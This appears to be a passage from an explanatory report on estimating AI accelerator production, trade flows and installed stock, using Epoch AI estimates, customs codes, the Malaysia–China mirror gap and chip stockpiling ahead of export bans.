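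Three formulas relate the number of accelerators made to the inputs required. Yield is the share of items that pass testing. Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes the dies and memory already attached to it.

**logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)**

**packaging wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)**

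**HBM spending = accelerators × gigabytes in each × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield**

Nvidia's B300 has two large dies and 288 gigabytes of HBM. We assume, in round numbers, that 60 dies fit on a logic wafer and 70% of them work, that 15 packages fit on a packaging wafer and 90% survive, and that HBM costs $15 a gigabyte. A logic wafer therefore has enough dies for 30 accelerators before losses. The table compares what a million B300s would need with Epoch AI's estimates of world supply in the last quarter of 2025.

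| Input | Needed for a million B300s | World supply in the quarter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers (5-nanometre class) | 53,000 | 640,000 | 8% |
| Packaging wafers | 74,000 | About 200,000 | 37% |
| HBM | $4.8 billion | $11.2 billion | 43% |

Supply figures must also be estimated. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's reported revenue from each generation of wafers by a likely price per wafer. In that quarter, revenue of $10.08 billion at $17,500 a wafer gives 576,000 wafers, and Epoch AI adds about a tenth for other foundries. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' year-end figures and assumes steady growth between them. It calculates the HBM total by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by that supplier's estimated market share.

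HBM supply sets the tightest limit in this example. Nvidia could have made at most 2.3 million B300s that quarter if they had used all the HBM on sale, whereas there were enough logic wafers for 12 million. A government that wanted an early, cheap indicator of accelerator production would do better to ask about HBM and advanced packaging than about wafers, because AI chips use most of the supply of both but only about a tenth of advanced logic. Few companies would have to answer, though that brings back the disclosure problem.

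The answers would also give an early indication of chip sales. Epoch AI assumes that the foundry finishes the logic wafer about ten weeks before a chip is sold, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before the sale. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging and HBM for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter.

Counting from components also includes unsold chips, which a count based on sales would miss. When the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Dividing that by the cost of making an H20 gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches press reports. These chips had used memory and packaging capacity that could have gone into other models.

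### Testing the estimates against each other

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI uses its sales figures to calculate the demand for components, but comparing them can still expose an overestimate of output. By this method, the four US designers used about 90% of the world's HBM and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. If Epoch AI had overestimated their output by more than about 11%, they would have needed more HBM than existed, unless it had also underestimated the supply. An underestimate would be harder to notice, since it would only make the unexplained remainder larger.

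The test is weaker for single quarters. Demand was 99% of packaging capacity in the first quarter of 2025 and 97% of HBM supply in the fourth quarter, which leaves almost no room for error in either figure. Shifting a few weeks of production from one quarter to the next could push demand past supply, so Epoch AI treats the quarterly gaps between supply and demand only as a rough signal.

Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. The research firm TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM spending at 68% in 2025, against Epoch AI's 69%. J.P. Morgan's figure for Broadcom's use of packaging wafers, 96,000, was well above Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google, though the bank may have included chips that Broadcom makes for other customers. The estimates may agree partly because analysts read the same supply-chain reports.

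Company disclosures are a better test, but there have been few. Jensen Huang's figures from late 2025, which count packages and exclude China, were four million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and three million Blackwells. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, so its total is only 2% too low, but its Blackwell figure is 15% too low. According to Epoch AI's log of changes, in January 2026 the group fixed a bug that had kept its Nvidia prices too high, found that its H100 and H200 total now exceeded what Nvidia had disclosed, and raised its price assumptions to compensate. Huang's figure is therefore no longer an independent check on the Hopper estimate.

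Amazon's disclosure led to a much larger correction. Epoch AI had inferred from the size of Amazon's data centres that the company had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. In a note in its January data, the group said it was relatively confident that shipments exceeded two million. In February 2026 Amazon said that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate by 44%. The case shows that estimating chip counts from the size of data centres can produce large errors, and that a single sentence from a company can greatly improve the statistics.

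Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, publishes more unit data than Nvidia does. Its 2025 annual report gives 127,673 chips made and 117,436 sold, so its stock should have grown by about 10,000. From the growth rates in the same report, Epoch AI calculates that the company made about 25,000 chips and sold about 39,000 in 2024. Epoch AI concludes that the chips made were accelerators and that the additional 14,000 sold were small processors for devices outside data centres. However, the production figure, like the sales figure, covers all product lines, and Cambricon may instead have sold chips from an earlier year's stock. A supply-and-use balance like the one in the cotton survey would show whether it did, but nobody publishes the opening stock. Other analysts support the estimate of 25,000 accelerators, so it may well be right, but the annual report alone does not establish it.

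### Totals, growth and error in autumn 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the designers it follows sold more than 10 million H100e of accelerators in 2025, bringing the cumulative total to about 20 million. These figures exclude chips from Intel, several start-ups, and Microsoft's and Meta's in-house designs, which Epoch AI thinks together make up less than 10% of world capacity. Meta said in March 2026 that it had installed hundreds of thousands of its own accelerators, most of which are weak.

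Total 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year to the second quarter of 2026. If that growth was steady, the cumulative total would have been around 32 million H100e by the middle of 2026, though this is only an extrapolation from the rounded figure for the end of 2025.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI, as the H100 went into mass production. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, by the end of July 2026.

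Google's output has recently grown faster than the average. Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that the combined capacity of each quarter's shipments doubled to 2 million H100e. The third-quarter chips therefore averaged about 2.5 H100e each. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* rates the TPU v7 at about 2.3 H100e, so, allowing for rounding, most of the chips shipped must have been v7s or more powerful chips.

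For most of its estimates, Epoch AI gives a range that it believes has a 90% chance of containing the true number. The top is typically about twice the bottom, but the width varies with the evidence, as the January 2026 data for the third quarter of 2024 show.

| Model | Central estimate | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 791,000 | 676,000 | 930,000 | 1.4 |
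| AMD MI300X | 94,000 | 75,000 | 119,000 | 1.6 |
| Google TPU v5e | 358,000 | 216,000 | 535,000 | 2.5 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 100,000 | 87,500 | 125,000 | 1.4 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,500 | 6,250 | 25,000 | 4.0 |

Epoch AI warns that its ranges for Huawei chips are not based on a revenue model, even though the 910B appears to be as well measured as Nvidia's H100. The full-year range for the 910B is 350,000 to 500,000 chips, which is too narrow to cover the disagreement among sources, since the *Financial Times* estimated 200,000 for 2024.

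Growth rates are probably more reliable than totals. If Epoch AI has set Nvidia's prices 15% too high in two successive years, both chip counts will be too low by the same proportion, but the growth between them will still be right. iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6-fold growth in capacity for running AI agents, which is much narrower than most of the ranges for units. This advantage disappears when the mix of models changes, because a mistake about which model Google was buying affects both the price and the computing power. Epoch AI recorded that a January 2026 correction to the mix and margins of Google's chips raised the estimate of Google's total computing power by 36%, but the number of chips by only 5%.

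These figures don't form a monthly series. Nvidia and Broadcom report quarterly, on fiscal calendars that don't match each other or the calendar year. Epoch AI fits their figures to calendar quarters by assuming that sales ran at a constant rate within each period. Splitting those quarters into months would produce smooth numbers but add no information, so a three-week halt in deliveries, for instance after a new export rule, would not be visible.

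### Huawei's chips and the dies from Taiwan

The estimates are least reliable for Huawei, which made roughly 6% of the world's accelerators in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Huawei does not publish sales of its Ascend chips, so Epoch AI cannot use the revenue method and instead combines other people's figures, which differ widely for 2025.

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
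| SemiAnalysis, a research firm | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein, a brokerage | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | – | About 300,000 | – |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 |

Epoch AI settles on 800,000 chips, mainly because SemiAnalysis explains its figures in more detail. It converts this to 530,000 H100e, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. The Commerce Department's figure is well below that range, since it would come to no more than about 160,000 H100e even if every chip were a 910C. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips that China made entirely by itself.

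That distinction matters because many of Huawei's dies came from Taiwan. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but in October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die. TSMC had apparently made it for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. US officials later told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies. The newer 910C contains two dies, so two million would be enough for a million chips, before losses in packaging.

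No production survey would have recorded these dies as Huawei accelerators. In Taiwan, they were ordinary foundry work for a Chinese customer that was allowed to buy them. In China, each finished Ascend would be counted as one of hundreds of billions of integrated circuits. Epoch AI's components estimates would also have missed the dies, because the estimates cover only wafers of the 5-nanometre class and newer, and TSMC made these dies on an older process.

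In the last quarter of 2024, the four US designers accounted for all but about $2.65 billion of the world's $7.5 billion of HBM, according to Epoch AI. By the next quarter, after the United States had restricted sales of HBM to China, the remainder had fallen to about $940 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped around seven million stacks of HBM to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone. That would be enough for 1.75 million 910Bs, which use four stacks each, or about 875,000 910Cs, which use eight each. Not all of the memory will have gone to Huawei, but the company still seems to have had access to enough dies and memory to make the 653,000 910Cs that SemiAnalysis estimates.

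The high and low totals could therefore both be right. Huawei may have assembled about 800,000 accelerators in 2025, of which only about 200,000 used dies made in China. The larger number should be used to estimate how much computing power China gained that year, while the smaller is a better guide to how many chips China could make once the foreign dies ran out. China's own foundries have had time to expand since, however.

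Mixing sources can reverse the apparent trend. Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to double its output of the 910C in 2026, from about 300,000 to about 600,000. Anyone who compared that plan with SemiAnalysis's figure of 653,000 for 2025 would conclude that production was about to fall by 8%. A short official series with a consistent definition would avoid that mistake, but it would need separate lines for accelerators assembled, dies made at home, dies bought abroad and dies still in stock. If the series counted only accelerators assembled, a company using up its last imported dies would look the same as one whose own factories were growing.

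## Following chips through customs statistics

Most accelerators cross at least one border between the packaging plant and the data centre, and each crossing should produce a customs declaration. Nearly every country publishes monthly totals from these declarations, by product and by partner country. That makes trade statistics the closest thing to an official monthly series on AI chips, although most of the product categories predate the chips and were not designed to count them.

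### From declaration to published figure

Suppose a Taiwanese company sells a server with eight H100s to a data centre in Texas. The seller files a declaration with Taiwanese customs, and the buyer or its broker files another with US customs. Each form gives a product code, a value, a quantity and a country. The US Census Bureau bases the trade figures it publishes on records that customs enforcement already generates, rather than on a survey of its own, according to AI Analytics, a website about public data.

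The product code comes from the Harmonized System (HS), the international classification that customs offices use to record goods. The first six digits mean the same thing in nearly every country. Governments can add further digits, and US codes have ten, but international databases mostly stop at six because the extra digits differ between countries.

In the published American figures, all shipments with the same code, country, port and month form one record. According to AI Analytics, the record has a value and one or two quantities, in units that depend on the code, such as kilograms or pieces. It doesn't name the buyer or seller. It also doesn't give the number of chips, because a server counts as one piece whether it contains eight accelerators or none.

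Customs records list imports by country of origin, where the goods were made or last substantially changed, and exports by destination, as far as the exporter knows it. If the Taiwanese server spends a week in a Singapore warehouse on its way to Texas, the American figures should still show an import from Taiwan, while Taiwan may show an export to Singapore. Exporting countries also usually record what the goods are worth when they leave, while most importing countries add freight and insurance. Two customs offices can therefore correctly record different partners and different values for the same server.

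### The four codes

Accelerators travel as loose chips, on boards and in finished servers, and the code changes at each stage of assembly.

| HS code | What it covers | Accelerator products | Other goods under the same code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processor and controller circuits | Loose packaged accelerators | Processors for phones, cars and PCs |
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete servers, such as Nvidia's DGX | Ordinary servers |
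| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | Server baseboards, such as Nvidia's HGX, which carry several GPUs | Other add-on units |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Graphics and accelerator cards | Gaming cards, cases and other parts |

Trade under the first code, 8542.31, is mostly in ordinary processors, but some analysts use it to measure trade in AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from a trade-data platform, takes the code as a proxy for AI accelerators and puts world imports at $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's entire computing revenue for the following year was about a third of that, and much of it came from chips that crossed borders on boards or in servers, under other codes.

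The United States has a narrower ten-digit code, 8542.31.0040, for GPUs alone. In *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, a note by US Federal Reserve staff, de Soyres, Haag and colleagues (2026) report that imports under this code are far lower than TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply. They suggest that the GPUs arrive inside graphics cards and servers, which have their own codes. This is very likely right, since few American data centres buy loose chips and much of the world's server assembly takes place abroad. The one official code with "GPU" in its description is therefore a poor guide to how many GPUs the country imports.

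Customs offices also classify the finished products differently. In July 2025, the United States and Taiwan each recorded roughly $13 billion of trade with the other under the last three codes in the table combined. The United States put most of it under 8471.50, while Taiwan put more under 8471.80 and 8473.30 than under 8471.50. A comparison of 8471.50 alone would therefore show far more American imports from Taiwan than Taiwanese exports to the United States.

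De Soyres and colleagues therefore add the three codes together, so the total doesn't depend on which one an official chose. They leave out 8542.31 because it mixes accelerators with other circuits, and 8471.30 because it covers laptops. By this definition, world trade in AI-related goods was more than $272 billion in the first half of 2025, up 65% from a year earlier. Its share of all goods trade rose from about 1% in 2018 to roughly 2% in 2025. Taiwan's exports of these goods to the United States were worth about 14% of its GDP in the second quarter of 2025.

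The staff note warns that the three codes also include products that have nothing to do with AI. In the Federal Reserve (2026) data behind the note's charts, world imports under the three codes were about $24 billion in January 2022 and $20 billion in February, before the H100 went on sale, and averaged about $45 billion a month in the first half of 2025. If ordinary trade in servers and computer parts had stayed at its early 2022 level, it would have made up about half of the "AI-related" total in 2025. The growth since 2022 is probably a better measure of the AI boom than the level, though some of it will be price increases, and importers bought early in the first quarter of 2025 to get ahead of tariffs.

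### Letting a language model choose the codes

Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, tried to solve the problem of mixed categories by using the full ten-digit US customs codes. There are thousands of these codes, too many to sort comfortably by hand, so Waugh built a tool that uses a language model to match each one to products used in building and running AI infrastructure. AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. Imports of these products grew by 73% from 2023 to 2025, while all other imports grew by 3%. The two began to diverge in early 2024.

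AI-related goods made up 15% of US imports in 2023, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*. The figures are consistent, since 73% growth in AI-related imports and 3% growth in other imports would raise that share to 23%. Mexico supplied roughly a quarter of the AI-related imports.

Waugh's 23% is a share of American imports and the Federal Reserve staff's 2% is a share of world trade, but most of the difference comes from which products they count. Waugh includes electrical equipment, networking gear, cooling systems and specialty materials, which make up nearly half of the trade he counts. The World Trade Organization also uses a broad definition, with around 100 product lines, and gets about 15% of world trade. A broad definition is useful for Waugh's purpose of measuring how much the AI boom has changed American trade, but not for counting chips.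 Using a simple accounting exercise, he estimates that the goods deficit would have been nearly $200 billion smaller in 2025 without the boom.

Even with ten-digit codes, the model can't separate shipments within a code. If it classes a type of transformer as AI-related, the code still includes transformers bound for hospitals and car plants. Tariffs may add to this mixing. The effective tariff rate was 4.5% on AI-related goods and 12.1% on other goods, largely because particular products were exempt. This gave importers with borderline products a reason to choose an exempt code.

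### Mexican assembly and other detours

The same accelerator can appear in trade figures several times. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sends boards with eight accelerators, worth $240,000, to a plant in Mexico. The plant builds them into a server worth $300,000 and sends it to Texas.

| Customs record | Value | Accelerators inside |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico imports the boards | $240,000 | 8 |
| United States imports the server | $300,000 | 8 |
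| World imports | $540,000 | 16 |
| Less Mexico's exports | −$300,000 | −8 |
| Remainder | $240,000 | 8 |

The eight accelerators appear as 16 in world imports. Subtracting Mexico's exports corrects the count and leaves the boards' value when they left Taiwan. For Mexico alone, the subtraction correctly gives zero chips, but it gives a value of minus $60,000 because the exports include the value that the Mexican plant added. In dollar statistics, a country that assembles servers for others can therefore appear to have negative net imports of AI hardware.

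Adding the three codes together makes the double counting worse. Under 8471.50 alone, this server would count once, when it entered the United States. With 8471.80 and 8473.30 included, the boards count as well. The Federal Reserve staff accepted this problem to resolve the disagreement between customs offices. That was reasonable for their purpose, measuring growth in trade, but it would be a bad choice for estimating how many accelerators exist. Even one country's imports can contain double counting. Waugh finds that Mexico is both a key market for American exports of AI-related goods and a key source of imports, so some American components probably leave the country and come back inside servers.

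Assembly abroad also produces some odd trade balances. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025), the United States has a surplus with South Korea in semiconductors and roughly balanced trade with Taiwan, though both are among the world's most important chip makers. Trade data record products in the form in which they cross the border, so a Taiwanese chip that reaches Texas inside a Mexican server is recorded as part of a computer imported from Mexico.

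Trading hubs cause a similar problem even when they assemble nothing. If a distributor in Singapore imports a server and sells it to Malaysia, both countries record an import of the same server. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that Singapore ranked third in the world for AI chip imports relative to GDP, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. He attributes this to Chinese demand that moved to neighbouring countries, which surely explains some of it. But a ranking by imports can't distinguish chips that stayed in a Malaysian data centre from chips that were re-exported.

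Press reports often fail to distinguish chips from computers. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* reported that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs from Taiwan in the first four months of that year, including $1.96 billion in March. The site had earlier put Taiwan's March exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $1.87 billion, and its *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives another $61 million for parts. Together these come to $1.93 billion, close to the $1.96 billion reported for GPUs, so the "GPU" figure probably covers computers and parts of every kind. The second article notes that the Taiwanese figures it used combine cheap notebooks with Nvidia's most expensive servers. AI servers almost certainly account for most of the jump, since notebooks can't explain one that large, but the figure still doesn't measure GPU imports.

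### Turning dollars into shares of computing power

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a database that uses customs records and figures for domestic production to estimate where the world's AI chips have ended up. Any estimate of this kind has to make roughly the following calculation for each country:

**computing power gained = (imports − re-exports) × AI share ÷ price per H100e + domestic production**

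The AI share is the proportion of trade under each code that is AI hardware. The estimate has to include domestic production because customs statistics don't record Huawei chips that go from a Chinese factory to a Chinese data centre. The price has to match the type of goods traded, since a complete server costs more than the chips inside it.

The price per H100e can change the result more than anything else in the formula. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US restriction in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts them as about 220,000 H100e, which works out to about $82,000 per H100e. An actual H100 or H200 cost about $25,600 on average in 2025. Converting the H20 imports at that price would give about 700,000 H100e, more than three times Epoch's figure. Customs codes don't distinguish an H20 from an H200, so choosing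 the right price requires other sources that show which models a country was allowed to buy and did buy.

Epoch AI's resulting shares, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, cover 2022 to June 2026. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter, gives some of the detail. The United States received 60% to 63% of new computing power each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so the average chip that went to China was at most about half as powerful as the average chip that went elsewhere.

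The rise in the American share is probably too large to be an artifact of the method, though the latest figure covers only six months and one large batch of deliveries could change it. The Chinese share is less certain, partly because estimates of Huawei's production differ by a factor of four. It also depends on which country's customs records an analyst uses. If chips reach China through a country that doesn't record exporting them, a calculation based on that country's exports counts them as still there, while one based on China's imports counts them in China. For servers from Malaysia, the two methods differ by billions of dollars.

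### The Malaysian gap

A comparison of one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods is known as mirror statistics. In principle the two should be nearly equal:

**mirror gap = importer's recorded imports − exporter's recorded exports**

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Juniewicz calls the $3.2 billion gap "consistent with" smuggling. The caution is warranted because gaps between two countries' records of the same trade, known as mirror gaps, are common in legal trade.

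Freight is the easiest innocent explanation to test. China's import values include freight and insurance, while Malaysia's export values don't. Statisticians often allow 6% to 10% for these costs. Ten per cent of Malaysia's $0.6 billion is $60 million, about a fiftieth of the gap. Freight and insurance would have to cost more than five times what the servers were worth to explain the whole gap.

Timing also explains little of the gap. A server that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would be in China's total for the two years but not in Malaysia's. If China's imports were spread evenly, at about $160 million a month, a full month's delay would account for about 5% of the gap. Expensive servers often travel by air, which takes days. Any servers still on their way at the end of 2025 would have reduced the gap.

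Classification deserves more weight as an explanation, given how differently the United States and Taiwan treat the same goods. Malaysian exporters might have declared as parts what Chinese importers declared as servers. This can be checked as Federal Reserve staff did, by adding up the neighbouring codes on both sides and seeing whether the gap closes. But a closed gap wouldn't rule out false declarations, because they can look the same in the published totals as an honest disagreement about codes. The 72 servers that Malaysian customs stopped in June 2026, for example, had papers describing them as "computer components".

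The best innocent explanation for the gap is the origin rule, under which China records imports by where the goods were made. If a factory in Malaysia builds an ordinary server and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. If the distributor then sells it to Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia. The server's whole value appears in the gap, though nobody has broken any rule. Data on Malaysia's server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore would help test this explanation. If those exports were small, or didn't grow along with the gap, indirect sales could not explain much of it.

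The same rule complicates the smuggling explanation. A server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should appear in China's figures as an import from Taiwan. It would be part of the $3.8 billion only if the importer declared it as Malaysian, or if somebody had done enough work on it in Malaysia to change its origin. Both are plausible, since a smuggler has good reason to break the link with the original seller, but the smuggling explanation requires the additional assumption that one of them happened.

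The legality of re-exports and transit is harder to judge. Countries generally leave goods in transit out of their trade statistics, so a server transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur may never be recorded as a Malaysian export. Legal transit could therefore produce a gap between the two countries' figures if China recorded the server as Malaysian. Smugglers also use transit. The Straits Times reported that the servers seized in June had arrived in the airport's free-trade zone with Malaysia listed as a transit destination. The 30 seized in October were in the same zone, and officials linked them to a syndicate behind five attempted smuggling operations, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Malaysia's permit files could show how much of the transit was legal after its controls began in July 2025.

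Smuggling would explain why the gap runs in this direction. A smuggler has to hide the shipment in Malaysia, where the records might reach American investigators. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so the Chinese importer has much less to hide. China would then have a fairly complete record of the trade, while Malaysia would have almost none. If hiding from Malaysian officials was the main motive, the gap should have widened after the permit requirement began. A gap that was already as large in 2024 would suggest fear of American enforcement or one of the innocent explanations.

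There is also physical evidence that the route exists. In November 2026 the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had matched the serial numbers of servers reportedly found in Shanghai to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Bloomberg had reported that one of the systems contained 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But this is very little evidence of the route's scale. The shipment seized in October was worth about $12.2 million, and filling the gap would take about 260 like it.

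Freight and timing explain at most a small part of the $3.2 billion. Smuggling probably accounts for a good deal of the rest, because it fits both the direction of the gap and the seizures, but indirect sales of Malaysian-made servers could also account for a substantial part. The gap is therefore not a measurement of smuggled chips. It is not an upper limit either, because it misses any shipment that importers also misdescribed in China and any that took another route. If all the missing servers held eight H100s each, at about $283,000 a server, they would contain about 90,000 chips, compared with Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by all routes through 2025. A gap like this is mainly useful to investigators as a reason to check other records, and C4ADS (2026) did so by combining South-east Asian trade data with Chinese government and corporate records.

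### A code for accelerators

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if loose accelerator chips, accelerator boards and servers containing accelerators each had their own customs code, and if importers and exporters had to state the number of accelerators in each shipment. American trade records already have room for a second quantity under some codes, so a rack of 72 accelerators could count as one machine in the first field and 72 accelerators in the second.

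The totals would no longer include laptops and ordinary servers. Countries that assemble or re-export could subtract the chips that left from those that arrived, as in the Mexican example, without the value of assembly work distorting the result. Mirror comparisons would also be more precise, because freight costs don't change a count of chips. Dividing value by number would show whether a shipment was plausibly priced and suggest which model it contained, though asking for the model directly would be better.

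A new code would do less about deliberate fraud. A shipper who now declares chips as "computer components" to hide them would not switch to the accelerator code, and transit cargo would stay out of the statistics unless governments decided to include it. The code would help indirectly, because recording honest trade consistently on both sides would leave fewer innocent explanations for a gap like Malaysia's.

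No country appears to have adopted such a code as of December 2026. The American GPU code covers only loose chips. The closest equivalent to a category for AI hardware is a 25% US tariff that took effect on 15 January 2026. Consilium Law explains that it applies to goods under 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30 that meet certain performance thresholds, and in practice to chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Importers therefore have to determine whether the chips in a shipment meet the thresholds, which is most of the work that a statistical code would require. The tariff covers only some accelerators and is meant to collect duty, but it shows that customs law can distinguish AI chips by performance.

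Any government could add a code for accelerators using its own national digits. A common six-digit code would need agreement at the World Customs Organization, which revises the Harmonized System only about every five years. Until then, the United States and Taiwan could usefully start by agreeing on which code servers belong under.

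## Estimating the installed stock and stockpiles

Production and customs figures are both flows. To find out how many chips a country has, an analyst must add up several years of flows and subtract the chips that left the country or stopped working:

**closing stock = opening stock + domestic output + imports − exports − retirements − losses**

This is the cotton balance with retirements in place of mill use. An owner retires a chip by switching it off for good, because it has failed or because newer chips do the same work on less electricity. Losses are chips that break in transit, burn or disappear. Owners don't publish how many chips they retire, so the analyst has to assume how long chips stay in use.

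The table gives figures for an invented country, in thousands of chips. The country starts 2024 with 140,000 chips, of which it bought 20,000 in 2021, 40,000 in 2022 and 80,000 in 2023. The chips bought in 2021 retire in 2024 if chips last three years, or in 2027 if they last six.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic output | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Imports | 175 | 340 | 650 |
| Exports | −24 | −48 | −66 |
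| Losses | −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Retirements, three-year life | −20 | −40 | −80 |
| **Closing stock, three-year life** | **280** | **560** | **1,120** |
| Retirements, six-year life | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Closing stock, six-year life** | **300** | **620** | **1,260** |

Doubling the assumed lifetime adds only 12.5% to the stock at the end of 2026, because the country doubles its purchases every year and so few of its chips are old. The difference is even smaller in computing power. If the 140,000 oldest chips were A100s, each worth about 0.32 H100e, and the rest were H100s, the two totals would be 1.12 million and 1.16 million H100e. But if the country had bought 160,000 chips every year for at least six years, doubling the lifetime from three years to six would double the stock from 480,000 chips to 960,000.

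Most published totals leave out retirements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) adds up the chips sold in recent years, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* acknowledges that its total for China ignores chips that have burnt out. The omission causes little error for now. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in H100e terms during 2025, so chips from before 2025 made up only a third of it by year-end. When growth slows, chip lifetime will become one of the most important numbers in the calculation, so someone will need to measure it before then.

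### Chips shipped and chips running

A chip can be in a country's stock for months before it is used. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, designers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The assembler then has to build and ship the server, and installation can take further weeks or months. Epoch AI does not adjust its headline figures for either delay.

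Good figures for the separate delays in transit, in assembly and in waiting for power don't seem to exist. Their combined effect depends on how fast the stock is growing:

**share of chips not yet running = 1 − 1 ÷ (annual growth factor ^ average delay in years)**

World capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, if chips took an average of one month to go from sale to operation, 8% of the computing power sold would not yet be running. The share would be 21% with a three-month delay and 38% with a six-month delay. For a stock of roughly 32 million H100e, a three-month delay would leave about 7 million H100e not yet running, which is more than Google owned at the end of 2025.

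The formula assumes that every chip waits equally long, but some buyers have a powered hall ready and others wait for a grid connection. If a tenth of new chips had to wait a full year for power and the rest started at once, about 6% of the stock would be idle. Electricity shortages could therefore seriously harm particular companies while only modestly affecting the world total.

Sales figures also omit chips that the seller still holds. Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, equal to about 3.5% of the 20 million H100e sold by then.

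### Buying ahead of a ban

US export controls have several times given Chinese companies a reason to stockpile chips, because each rule banned sales of models that had been legal. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to estimate how many of the main Nvidia models China bought before each ban.

| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
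| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Average purchases rose from about 8,000 chips a month in the first period to 20,000 in the second and roughly 100,000 in the third. Stockpiling would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary growth in demand after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The H20 was also weaker, so buyers needed more chips. Period totals can't show whether orders jumped in the final weeks, and even a jump would not show whether the chips were stored or used immediately.

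The evidence of stockpiling is stronger for high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped about seven million stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024, just as US controls on that memory were coming into force. By the same firm's count, Huawei needed about 5.8 million stacks for all its 2025 output, so Samsung's December shipments alone would have covered it. Other Chinese designers took some of the memory, but it is hard to see why Chinese companies would have needed so much at once unless they were building a reserve.

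A stockpile delays the effect of a ban. A country that installs 20,000 accelerators a month and has 100,000 in storage can keep installing them at that rate for five months after imports stop. During that time, its customs figures would show a collapse in imports while its data centres grew as before. An official would wrongly conclude from imports alone that the ban had worked at once, or from data centres alone that it had failed.

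### Assigning chips to owners

Epoch AI estimates which companies own the chips by dividing up its sales totals, as its *Methodology* explains. Chips that a cloud company designs for itself are easy to assign, so Epoch AI attributes all TPUs to Google and all Trainiums to Amazon. It puts Huawei's Ascends in a single category for Chinese customers. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and often sells to them through server makers.

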